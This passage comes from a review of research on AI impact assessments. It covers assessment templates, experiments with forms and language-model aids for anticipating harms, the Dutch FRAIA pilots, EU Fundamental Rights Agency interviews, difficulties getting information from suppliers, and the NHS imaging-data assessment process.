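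The US entry has the weakest connection. AI Fairness 360 is IBM's collection of methods, and the objection concerns one of them, whose documentation cites research based on the 80% threshold. Chile's entry is also odd, because Kaye and Dixon count its purchasing terms among the seven but elsewhere praise Chile for requiring agencies to evaluate their fairness metrics as well as their AI systems.

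The review is good evidence that official guidance included disputed methods by 2023. It doesn't show how often people used these methods or whether they led to any wrong decisions.

Kaye and Dixon also describe "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system looks fair for each broad group but treats a smaller group badly. Suppose the council has equal numbers of qualified applicants in four groups, and the software rejects 40% of older women, 40% of younger men, and nobody else. It would reject 20% of each sex and 20% of each age group. Someone filling in a form that covered sex and age separately would find no difference.

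The main proposed remedy is better labelling that gives a tool's developer, its release date, any test results, and the situations in which people should and shouldn't use it.

### A list of questions for judging an assessment

Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, propose a way to compare assessment processes. The three University of Amsterdam researchers drew on work about how to judge privacy, environmental, health and human rights assessments, as well as recent proposals for AI. They arrived at 25 questions, five under each of these headings:

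- **Normative framework:** for example, whether the organisation can stop a project if the harm is too great
- **Process:** whether independent assessors carry out the work
- **Methodology:** whether there are scales for likelihood and severity
- **Engagement:** whether outsiders find out what happened to their comments
- **Oversight:** whether the report explains how the assessment influenced the design

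The question about design is especially useful. If more forms required an answer, researchers would have some evidence of whether assessments change anything, though organisations might exaggerate in their answers.

Skoric and colleagues' list of questions seems less useful for identifying ethics washing than their paper suggests, because most of the questions are about what a process requires, and a company can require consultation and then ignore it. The list also has no weights, so a process could satisfy 24 questions and fail only the one about stopping a harmful project. It uses international human rights law as the basis for judging harm, which is a contested choice. The 2024 paper doesn't apply the list to existing assessments and leaves that for later work.

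Applying five of the questions to two current regimes gives an idea of what has changed since the earlier reviews.

| Question, in simplified form | Canada's AIA and directive | Article 27 of the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a bad result stop the system? | No score rules a system out, but the riskiest need senior approval | Article 27 doesn't say so, though other provisions may require suspension |
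| Must the assessor weigh benefits against harms? | No; the government dropped a draft question about this | No |
| Must the organisation consult affected people? | No, though consultation earns points | No; a recital only says that deployers "could" involve them |
| Does anyone outside the project review the result? | Expert reviewers, from Level II upwards | The regulator receives the completed template, but the deployer needn't wait for a reply |
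| Must the organisation publish the findings? | Yes, before the system goes into use | Most public authorities publish a summary; private deployers publish nothing |

Binding rules now require verification and publication more often than the tools of 2020 did, but participation has changed much less. Canada's newer question about what would happen without the system is also a step towards a baseline study, although a department can answer it without measuring anything.

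### Later reviews

No later review appears to have repeated the 2021 count. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) is a review of earlier reviews of practical approaches to AI ethics, with a focus on health. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) complained that impact assessment reports lacked a basis in regulation and often concentrated on a single topic, such as privacy, without considering how people would actually use the system.

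More recent work has mostly broadened the subject. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) covers general methods for assessing AI risk and the laws that create a need for them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* describes the MIT AI Risk Repository as the most comprehensive collection of AI risks. The repository's 2026 version contains many hundreds of risks from 74 frameworks, but it lists similar risks from different frameworks separately, so the total overstates the number of distinct risks.

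Reviewers of frontier developers' safety policies have gone further by grading the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out to do this, noting that two earlier papers had proposed grading criteria without applying them. Other reviewers had already found unclear definitions of thresholds and raised doubts about whether the measurements were valid. The grades apply only to the written policy, so a company could get a good grade for a policy it doesn't follow.

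Document reviews also go out of date quickly. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, says Article 27 takes effect in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed that date. Change has been slower in India. Government papers there recommended an AI impact assessment in 2021, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the country still has no legal requirement for one. Its data protection rules do require certain major data handlers to commission a data protection impact assessment and an audit every year.

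*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes adding a system's degree of autonomy to the assessment template. The council would then record whether the software only scores applications or can also email rejections by itself. Both versions might have the same 12-point gap, but if the software emailed rejections itself, recruiters could not catch a mistake before the applicant heard about it.

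## What experiments with assessment forms have found

A few researchers have given people a form, or some other aid for listing harms, and recorded what the participants wrote and thought. Apart from one study of online crowd workers, these experiments had between 13 and 54 people.

### Three forms in one class

In the study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, researchers gave 38 students in an elective AI ethics course one of three forms to complete during an 80-minute online class in March 2023. The forms were Canada's AIA, Microsoft's template and a questionnaire from the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of US federal technology officials. The students worked in teams of three or four and played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Half of them assessed a realistic video chatbot that people could use for any purpose. The others assessed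 the same technology as a tool for first-round job interviews.

Each student answered the same questions before and after the exercise. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | US council (12 students) | Canada (12) | Microsoft (14) | All (38) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern about generative AI | 4.08 → 4.50 | 4.08 → 4.17 | 3.86 → 4.29 | 4.00 → 4.32 |
| Excitement about it | 4.25 → 4.25 | 4.08 → 3.75 | 4.00 → 3.86 | 4.11 → 3.94 |
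| Responsibility of machine learning experts | 4.42 → 4.58 | 3.83 → 4.25 | 4.4 → 4.64 | 4.24 → 4.50 |

Half the students also changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product.

The differences between the forms are too small to rely on. Concern rose by a total of one point among the 12 students who used Canada's form and five points among the 12 who used the US one, so a few students could account for the gap. The researchers ran no significance tests and call the numbers suggestive. No group discussed the product without a form, so an hour of conversation about AI alone might have raised concern just as much.

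The students' written answers are better evidence that the forms mattered. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had Microsoft's template. Several with the US form, the only one with a question about under-18s, added effects on children. Some students also raised issues that no one in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses among people who never use the product. Students who mentioned children may just have remembered a question they had read a few minutes earlier, but even that would be useful in a real assessment. A form's omissions matter for the same reason. If the council's form had no question about people who decide not to apply, its assessors might never think of them.

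The students found many omissions. One pointed out that Canada's form had no questions about accessibility or about which groups could suffer most. The government has since added a question about accessibility. Another student thought Microsoft's template covered little beyond privacy and non-discrimination. Students wanted more specific advice on mitigations, and one noticed that Canada's form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it should contain. Some couldn't tell how their answers became points.

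Teams assessing the general-purpose chatbot had a more basic problem, because parts of the forms depended on knowing what people would use it for. Many students also had to guess because they had too little information about the system. The researchers had given them only a one-paragraph description, which was realistic for an early product idea but makes it hard to tell which problems came from the forms and which from the exercise.

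### A template tested on readers

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tried to design a better template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They went through five versions, until no significant new problems came up. The final template has sections on the system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. It groups risks by whether they come from the technology, from people's interaction with it or from its wider effects on society, because practitioners had struggled to imagine realistic risks for one type of stakeholder at a time.

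To test the template, the researchers filled it in for an app that helps people in meetings, using answers from two people who had worked on the app. Eight practitioners from the same company and five compliance experts then read this report and a baseline report. The baseline had nearly the same content, arranged under the headings that Stahl and colleagues had found typical, but it didn't list benefits. Participants spent up to 15 minutes on each report, in alternating order, and rated both on 12 statements.

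On average, they rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, but only slightly more suitable for other kinds of AI system. They found both reports easy to navigate. The new report's lowest rating for completeness was on the EU AI Act, even though the Act was one of the three frameworks the team had designed the template around.

The 13 people in this comparison preferred one presentation of finished answers, but none of them filled in a form, so the result is weak evidence that the template would help a team notice a harm. The addition of benefits may also partly explain the higher rating for completeness. The paper describes the eight practitioners as new to the project, but it lists almost exactly the same ages, specialisms and years of experience for them as for the first eight who helped design the template. That may be a clerical error, but if they were the same people,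 they were judging their own work.

### Whether a crowd can anticipate harms

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) tested whether asking more people can catch what a small team overlooks. It used responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had read short descriptions of algorithms used by governments in the US, rated whether each could have negative impacts on society, and explained their ratings. These responses were originally collected to help journalists find stories. After a filter removed about a third of the explanations as inadequate, 2,560 remained, covering 745 algorithms. The researchers used a statistical model to sort these into topics, then merged the topics by hand into 21.

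On average, a single reviewer raised about 3 topics per algorithm. Two reviewers raised 5 between them, three raised 6.5, four raised 7.8 and five raised 8.7, so each extra reviewer added fewer topics than the one before. The figure for five reviewers is the least certain because only a fifth of the algorithms had five usable explanations.

Some of the extra topics were valuable. One algorithm identified factories that might need inspection, and its designers presumably had safety in mind. Reviewers pointed out that if the algorithm led to unnecessary closures, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer.

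But a count of 8.7 topics doesn't mean 8.7 harms, because three of the 21 topics only record whether a comment was positive, neutral or negative, and another is efficiency, which reviewers often mentioned as a benefit. The crowd was also optimistic, and disagreed in 61% of its ratings that the algorithm could harm society. The comments didn't clearly cover some items on an established list of ethical concerns: algorithms that nobody can explain, gradual changes to society, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Barnett and Diakopoulos think different questions might have brought out some of these.

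No experts or developers assessed the same algorithms, so it is unclear whether the crowd found anything a competent team would have missed. The workers also weren't necessarily people affected by the algorithms. Five strangers might think of discrimination by the council's software, but a woman returning to work after ten years at home would probably know more about how a career break looks on an application.

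### Language models as assistants

More recent experiments use language models to suggest harms. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach people who regard responsible AI (RAI) as paperwork. They advertised the study as being about machine learning evaluation in general and recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not advocates for responsible AI.

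Each participant completed two fairness sections of Microsoft's template for a project of their own. They did the first without help. For the second, they saw two stories, written by a language model, about how their project could hurt someone. One group got ordinary stories from a single prompt. The other got vivid stories, which the researchers' software had revised to make them more concrete, severe and surprising. In one vivid story, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

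| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes, first task → second task | 7.5 → 8.3 | 5.4 → 16.6 |
| Harms listed, first task → second task | 1.46 → 1.31 | 1.31 → 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The ordinary stories made almost no difference. Participants tended to skim them, and one wrote only that the harm was "as was mentioned in the generated scenarios". The vivid stories made people work harder. One participant who had said that stereotyping didn't apply to their system recognised the problem in a story and added it to the form.

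However, in a separate check of 240 stories, a language model rated 89% of the vivid ones relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Its ratings mostly matched a researcher's on a sample.

The task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the change from one task to the next. The comparison between the two kinds of story is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random. However, spending more time can be a sign of confusion, and nobody rated whether the additional harms were likely or important. Two months later, the researchers contacted 25 participants, and nine replied. Six of the nine had seen vivid stories, and they described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, but people who had changed nothing may have been less inclined to reply.

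#### What teams did with an AI tool

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes a comparison of teams with and without an AI tool. In ten workshops, 54 people listed benefits, risks and mitigations for either a companion chatbot or a system that helps allocate donor kidneys. Half the teams had a tool based on GPT-4.1 that could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find similar past incidents.

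| Items listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

The teams with AI listed 48% more items for the chatbot and 41% more for the kidney system. (The paper's text gives 22% for the kidney system, which matches the increase in benefits alone.) Only 16 of the 79 additional items for the chatbot and 4 of the 40 for the kidney system were risks. If the main purpose of an assessment is to find harms, the totals greatly overstate how much the tool helped.

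Paid raters who worked in law or AI engineering judged the chatbot risks from the AI-assisted teams slightly more plausible (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56) but no more original. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to the system and their mitigations seemed slightly more effective, but their benefits were less specific. No other differences for the kidney system were statistically significant.

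The researchers also noticed that people tended to think of long-term risks and effects on society, while the tool mostly suggested failures of the technology. This suggests that a model can add to a team's list but would be a poor replacement for the team. The researchers didn't match the lists item by item, so they can't say how many of the model's suggestions people would have missed without it.

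There is little sign that the tool made people lazy. Fewer than a quarter of the AI-assisted teams' ideas came directly from the tool. If that share held for the chatbot, people in those teams wrote at least 180 items themselves, more than the 163 from the teams without AI. Participants often wanted to develop their own ideas first, and people who tried an earlier version found its unprompted suggestions intrusive. However, one participant said that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" near the deadline.

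The chatbot teams with AI also finished less anxious than those without it and more willing to recommend the product to a friend. In the classroom study, by contrast, concern rose. The researchers count the chatbot teams' lower anxiety as an improvement, but that is doubtful because the chatbot was no safer at the end of the workshop than at the beginning.

All these results come from very few teams. The chatbot comparison had three workshops with AI and three without, and the kidney comparison had two of each, so one unusually talkative group could have changed the totals. Newer models might also be better at suggesting risks than GPT-4.1 was.

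#### Drafting and rating

In *Privy* (2025), 24 practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments for AI products, 12 with help from a language model and 12 with a template. Privacy experts gave the language-model group significantly higher ratings for the risks they identified, their mitigations and the assessments as a whole. This is the clearest result in favour of AI assistance, although a better document doesn't necessarily mean its writer understood the product better.

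A model could also rate the harms. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used one to estimate how severe ordinary people would consider the harms in short fictional scenarios, before and after a government or company took action. On the test scenarios, the model's severity ratings correlated with people's at 0.79. Yet on a larger set of scenarios, people hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability score of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The simulation was meant for comparing policies rather than completing assessments, and it estimated only perceived harm. But it suggests that if a model fills in the severity column of an assessment, a single rating of "high" could match the average opinion and hide a disagreement that the assessors ought to discuss.

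### What a set task leaves out

Experiments of this kind can isolate the effect of a form. A researcher could give 20 teams a description of the council's software, give half of them a form with a question about people who never apply and the other half the same form without it, and count how many teams in each group mention those people. If the teams were assigned at random, a large difference between the groups would almost certainly be due to the question.

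The same control removes much of what makes a real assessment difficult. The student who played the product manager had no sales target, nobody had signed a contract for the software, and no team had to tell a senior manager that the launch should be delayed. Nahar and colleagues' participants did assess their own projects, but a researcher was watching and no decision depended on their answers. A form that works well under these conditions might achieve little when finding a serious harm means missing a deadline.

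None of the researchers checked whether the harms on the lists later happened. A closer check would be to give teams the information that was available before a real system launched, then count how many of its now-known harms they predict. Tests of language models would need obscure or unpublished cases, because their training data may include accounts of the famous ones. Even if a team predicted every harm, someone with the authority to change the system would have to act on the predictions, and only a trial inside a working organisation could show whether that person would.

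## What pilots and interviews with practitioners have found

The Dutch government has piloted its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) in working organisations. Researchers have also interviewed practitioners or studied the assessments that a single company carried out. The pilots and studies largely agree about what practitioners find hard, but they offer very little evidence of whether anyone changed a system as a result.

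### How the Dutch FRAIA works

Utrecht University developed the FRAIA for the Dutch interior ministry and tested it in early 2021 with four public bodies, including the tax authority and the city of Amsterdam. A public body can use it before developing or buying an algorithm, or to evaluate one it already has. The FRAIA covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI.

The English version, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), has 99 pages and four parts. The first covers why the team wants the algorithm, the second covers the data and how the algorithm processes it, and the third covers how the organisation will use the results. The fourth is about fundamental rights. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, a page by the tool's developers, explains that the team works out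 which rights the algorithm could affect, how likely that is, how serious it would be for a person, and whether the effect is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose. Here the council would have to decide whether saving its recruiters' time justified the harm to qualified women below its cut-off.

The FRAIA doesn't produce a score. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), a report on the pilots, explains that a team that finds an algorithm's effect on rights disproportionate has a reason to change or stop the project. A favourable conclusion doesn't mean that the project should go ahead.

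The form lists 16 roles that an organisation might include. It suggests involving a legal adviser, a project leader and someone who knows the field throughout, but a citizen panel and an interest group in only one part each.

### The fifteen pilots

In 2023 Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government technology specialists, guided public bodies through the FRAIA. Straatman and colleagues list 15 pilots, but OECD (2025) counts 16. Eight took place in municipalities, including two in The Hague. The others were at the tax authority, the military police, the education inspectorate, two provinces, the government's digital identity agency and the Open State Foundation, whose pilot on generative AI was unfinished when the report came out.

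The algorithms ranged from machine learning to fixed business rules. Four pilots concerned municipal social services, and two concerned enforcement and public order. The report gives only the general field of each algorithm and keeps participants' comments anonymous, so outsiders can't compare any assessment with the system it covered.

Almost all the organisations chose to assess an algorithm that was already developed or in use. This limited what the assessment could influence, since teams were discussing choices that developers had made weeks or months earlier. At that stage a team can still add a safeguard, but it's much harder to decide that the organisation never needed the algorithm.

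The ministry first invited only municipalities, then widened the invitation because too few applied, but still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations wanted to join but had too few staff to do so before 2024.

### How much time and expertise an assessment takes

The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually over three days, plus a half-hour introductory meeting and a half-hour evaluation. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants, so the discussion alone takes 20 to 40 person-hours. Two or three facilitators would raise that to 30 to 55, excluding preparation and any follow-up work.

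Five hours was ample for many organisations but too short for several others. The Rijks ICT Gilde had told participants beforehand that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA, so five hours is a reasonable estimate for an introduction to the tool but probably too low for a thorough assessment. For example, a team could discuss data quality in a session, but it might need a separate investigation to find out whether the data was good.

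Before the discussion began, some organisations couldn't tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or whether it affected a fundamental right. They wanted a quick preliminary check to avoid spending hours on a harmless system. One suggested starting with the part on rights and stopping there if the algorithm affected none. Straatman and colleagues discourage this because they think a team needs the earlier parts to reach a sound conclusion, and because some pilots found serious ethical problems even though no fundamental right was at stake.

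Organisations faced a trade-off in choosing participants. Groups ranged from three to 20 people. In some of the larger ones, people who knew little about the case slowed the discussion, which frustrated those who knew it well. One participant had been told to attend but didn't "really understand why". When organisations invited only people who could answer the questions, though, nobody was there to challenge the answers. If the council invited only its head of recruitment and the software's provider, they would finish the assessment quickly, but they might not ask what happens to women returning from a career break.

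Participants valued the outside facilitators, who could ask basic questions and had no stake in the outcome. Some organisations expected to manage alone next time, while others still wanted help interpreting the questions, identifying the rights involved and judging how severely an algorithm affected those rights.

A large company that trained its own staff had similar problems. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments from an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries, and interviewed eight of its employees. The assessments covered systems for recommending content, personalising it and managing subscriptions. The company set central requirements in 2021, and each product team had a trained representative who helped the team complete a form with more than two dozen questions.

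Even so, teams lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the platform's guidance called for. They often struggled to put problems they had identified on their own ahead of other commitments until the company made that work an official priority. They also found academic terms for harms too vague to act on. For example, the platform taught them the category "harms of allocation", which covers unfair access to opportunities or resources. In practice, this could mean that an artist with too few tracks never got an automatically generated compilation, a problem an engineer could look for and fix. Teams asked for more such examples and for case studies of colleagues who had done the work well.

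### What assessors look at and which rights they overlook

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 and concerned systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The agency also held focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public.

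None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and many of their assessments were informal. Staff at one provider of employment software met every quarter to discuss the assumptions behind their test data. A respondent said this "operated as a risk management system" even though the company never called it one. An organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin relied on what a respondent called "unspoken premises" that the system would not compromise people's rights.

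Respondents knew more about discrimination than those in the agency's 2020 study, but in four of the five areas, none mentioned a right central to that area.

| Area | What providers and deployers mainly raised | Right that no respondent mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | Discrimination; privacy and data protection | Right to education |
| Employment | Discrimination | Freedom to choose an occupation and right to work |
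| Law enforcement | Discrimination, raised by one of three | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | Discrimination and data protection, each raised by five of eight | Right to social security and social assistance |

Respondents sometimes recognised a harm without naming the right it could affect. Several in education saw that software for assessing children's reading could rate a child wrongly, which is the main way it could affect the right to education. One deployer realised that the software might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and asked the provider to adjust the texts. But someone who thinks of this only as an accuracy problem may not ask what the school does with the score, such as whether it moves a child to a lower level of teaching.

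Two respondents from providers in the asylum field saw no risk to the right to asylum. One of them worked on software that identifies an applicant's dialect, and later accepted that the result might influence the asylum decision. An expert pointed out that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials may presume that the applicant is lying.

Respondents also disagreed about whether particular systems were safe. An organisation that used software to predict risks among prisoners said two audits had found no bias in the variables. An expert said the same system appeared to give Roma prisoners consistently higher risk levels. Interviews can't establish who is right, but both could be, because auditors might find nothing wrong with each variable separately even if the combination produces higher risk levels for one group.

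#### What the agency recommends

Of the agency's seven opinions, the most relevant to assessment forms is that guidance for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) should always cover privacy and data protection, discrimination, and access to a remedy. The guidance should also explain which other rights matter in each field and give practical examples. This seems a sensible response to the omissions in the table, since a form for schools could include a question about education. The agency also wants investment in research on which mitigations work, especially in testing for bias, and enough money, staff and expertise for the bodies that check organisations' self-assessments.

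Three of the opinions concern which systems the AI Act covers. The agency wants a broad definition of AI, because simpler statistical methods can discriminate too. It also wants the Commission to monitor and narrowly interpret an exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform only a "preparatory task". Providers judge whether their own systems qualify. Exempt systems aren't classed as high-risk, so their deployers don't need to do a FRIA. Dialect software might count as preparatory even though a wrong result could contribute to the rejection of an asylum claim. Classification is also a problem in practice, since in some interviews people disagreed about how to classify the same system.

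The interviews took place long before the FRIA duty was due to apply, and many respondents were waiting for guidance. The agency's findings therefore describe where organisations started rather than how well they comply with the law. Many respondents were optimistic that the Act would help them build better systems and compete on equal terms.

### Getting information from suppliers

Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, reports that many companies struggle to get the information they need from AI suppliers to complete an assessment. The report comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with corporate members, which consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop, meetings and individual interviews. A law, a new product or a business risk typically prompted an assessment, which then broadly followed the usual steps.

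A supplier may withhold information to protect trade secrets, but often it can't answer the buyer's questions. A generative model's training data may be too large for anyone to examine fully, and the developer may not be able to explain how the model reaches its results. The buyer may also be talking to a salesperson or a lawyer who doesn't know the technical details. A supplier that built its product on another company's model may never have received the information. If the council asked its provider whether the language model inside the hiring software had learned to associate certain jobs with men, the provider might have to ask the model's developer, which has no contract with the council and little reason to reply.

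Some companies said that suppliers had become more open in recent years. Several developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe how they built and tested a model. One company suggested persuading suppliers to share information by pointing to its legal obligations and to the damage that secrecy could do to a supplier's reputation. A bank said its regulators expected it to question suppliers, which strengthens a buyer's position. Berrick also advises companies to ask fewer questions, find someone at the supplier who can answer them and, if necessary, look for another product.

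Companies may also examine well-known suppliers less closely. This saves time, and a large supplier may well have tested its model more carefully than a small one. But a supplier's reputation is weak evidence of how its model will perform in a particular use.

In some Dutch pilots, the outside developer attended the assessment sessions. Officials left with a better understanding of the algorithm, and the developers generally found the sessions instructive. Several developers also found them very time-consuming and said the client would have to pay for the extra hours. One described a possible "catch-22": if a team carries out the assessment early enough to influence the design, nobody yet knows enough to answer the questions. A client could partly address both problems by including the developer's hours in the contract and scheduling a second session after testing.

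Ashar and colleagues found that information was hard to get even within a single company. Product teams depended on systems that belonged to other teams and often couldn't persuade those teams to prioritize a problem. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Greater openness from suppliers would help, but someone also has to be responsible for problems that span several systems.

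### Rating risks and judging mitigations

Companies often found it hard to tell whether a mitigation had reduced a risk enough. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in pre-launch tests after its developer adds a safeguard. Real users may write differently from the testers, so the improvement might not last. Some risks also have no standard measure, and the right measure of bias can depend on who might be at a disadvantage.

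Staff at the streaming platform had the same difficulty. Its form prompted teams for a threshold at which they would correct unequal effects on listeners or creators. Teams said they lacked suitable metrics, a baseline for comparison and an agreed threshold, and wanted the company to supply them. In the Dutch pilots, participants often couldn't tell when they had answered a question well enough. The form had no guidelines on this, and Straatman and colleagues warn that teams could treat the assessment as a formality.

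The companies in Berrick's study set their own limits on risk, which varied by activity. One had no tolerance for cybersecurity risks but was more willing to accept the risks of lending to teenagers, though a bad loan would hurt the teenager as well as the company. Many companies said they used AI impact assessments to find risks to the business as well as to other people.

Commercial pressure can also affect how organizations respond to a high risk rating. According to Berrick, risk managers who warn that a use of AI is very risky may meet resistance, and their leaders may tell them to focus on managing the risk instead. That could be reasonable if a good safeguard exists, but if nobody can measure whether the safeguard works, the manager has no firm basis for saying that the remaining risk is still too high.

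Human oversight was the most popular safeguard in the EU agency's interviews. The agency warns against relying on it alone, because people can defer too readily to a system's output and have biases of their own. A provider of reading software said its product posed no risk to fundamental rights because it didn't replace human judgement. That argument would be stronger with figures on how often teachers disagreed with the software and whether the teachers were right.

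### What happened after the assessment

Participants in the Dutch pilots said that they had learned from colleagues in other roles and better understood why fundamental rights mattered. One said the FRAIA had "brought things to light" on which the organisation needed to act. In some pilots, participants found ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible for the project. Straatman and colleagues don't report whether anyone then altered or stopped an algorithm, and it is unclear how many algorithms changed across the pilots. Facilitators asked participants what they would do with the results, sometimes immediately after the last session, before they had time to act. Utrecht University generally had no access to the completed forms.

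The form itself may have made action less likely. One complaint was that it had no action list, so a team could spend an hour on a serious problem and finish with a good description of it but no person responsible for fixing it and no deadline.

One organisation covered in the EU agency's interviews used AI in employment and measured bias by gender and age. According to the agency's paraphrase of a respondent, this raised awareness but "unfortunately did not lead to" any new process, measure or policy. The organisation had done what much of the guidance recommends, including measuring the effect on different groups, but nobody had to act on the result.

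Ashar and colleagues report more changes. They credit the assessments with helping to reduce the use of unnecessary data, add safeguards against unintentionally promoting content, and start formal projects that improved recommendations and search. But they don't say how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or give before-and-after measurements. They also acknowledge that assessments don't always produce solutions or make their effects visible. The platform turned problems found in the assessments into work plans for its teams, so it could presumably have counted how many plans the teams completed.

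Their interviews suggest that employees were less motivated when they felt they had to complete an assessment because it was the right thing to do but couldn't see what would follow from it. Specific tasks, recognition from managers and goals in performance reviews helped. These are the opinions of eight employees, but they fit the complaint from the Dutch pilots, since a team with no action list has no specific tasks.

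### What the Netherlands has done since

Before the report on the pilots appeared, the Dutch cabinet had said that the government must carry out a human rights assessment of all its new high-risk AI and algorithms. It allowed public bodies to publish the results in a national register of algorithms. Straatman and colleagues concluded that the FRAIA needed further work before it could serve as a compulsory assessment or as the FRIA under the AI Act. They recommended adding a quick preliminary check, clarifying the questions, merging the FRAIA with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and creating a shared pool of facilitators for small public bodies that couldn't justify training their own. They also suggested working out when one municipality could reuse another's assessment of the same algorithm.

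The FRAIA is still in use. *AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, describes it as one of two instruments that public bodies commonly use, along with the central government's model DPIA. One expert told the EU agency about an organisation that helps clients with the FRAIA but has also developed a simpler version with questions about 50 fundamental rights. The client first explains what the system does and where, which lets the assessors rule out irrelevant rights. This addresses the complaint that the FRAIA takes too long. But a client may rule out a right too early, as the dialect software's provider first did with the right to asylum.

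The journal article *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman, June 2025) draws on the same 15 pilots to make recommendations for people who run the sessions. It is therefore not an independent test of the tool.

### Making an assessment a condition for getting data

England's National Health Service (NHS) worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, on a different approach. The NHS was planning a database of medical scans called the National Medical Imaging Platform. Companies and researchers who wanted to use the scans, for example to train a new medical product, would have to complete an assessment as part of their application.

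The process has seven stages, according to the full report on the project. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out its main elements:

- The applicants carry out a "reflexive exercise", in which they think through the project's possible effects.
- They take part in a workshop where patients and members of the public can raise concerns.
- The NHS decides whether to give them access to the data.
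- The assessment becomes public.
- The applicants keep the assessment up to date as the project develops.

The workshop gives patients a more definite role than the FRAIA does. Suppose a company wants chest scans to train software that decides which patients a specialist should see first. A patient with severe lung disease might point out that people who struggle to hold their breath get blurrier scans. If the software handled blurry scans badly, it could rank some of the sickest people too low. The company could then test for this before building the product. The workshop doesn't give patients a veto, because the NHS decides whether to grant access.

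The process's main strength is that someone outside the project decides whether applicants get the data they need. A weak answer could lead to refusal, whereas in the Dutch pilots an organisation could finish the discussion and carry on as before. The NHS would lose much of its influence once it had handed over the scans, unless the terms of access let it withdraw them.

The institute based the design on a literature review and 20 interviews with people who had an interest in the process, according to *Event round-up* by techUK, a British technology trade association. The trial began in spring 2022, according to slides from the NHS AI Lab (2022), and the NHS Transformation Directorate lists the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as one of the collections involved. These sources describe a trial in progress and don't establish whether a workshop ever changed a product or whether the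 NHS refused anyone because of an assessment.

### Why practice may look better than it is

Every organisation in the Dutch pilots volunteered. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the feedback more positive, and that organisations were less likely to submit a very risky or controversial algorithm. *FRAIA in Action* (2024), a Government of the Netherlands interview about the pilots, says in its title that participants are "always positively surprised". That may be accurate for people whose employer chose to take part and who had expert facilitators in the room, but it is much weaker evidence about a municipality that has to complete the form by a deadline, without help, for an algorithm it has already paid for.

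The researchers also had ties to the tools or companies they studied. Utrecht University designed the FRAIA, supervised half of the pilots and offers a course on running it, and Muis was one of the tool's original authors. Ashar and colleagues thank the platform they studied for supporting the research, and the employees they interviewed were talking about their employer's process. The article doesn't name the platform, but two of its authors work at Spotify and a third used to. The companies in Berrick's report spoke anonymously, which probably made them more candid, but many belonged to the organisation that published it. Berrick also describes findings with words such as "many" and "some" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether 15 companies or 50 had trouble with suppliers.

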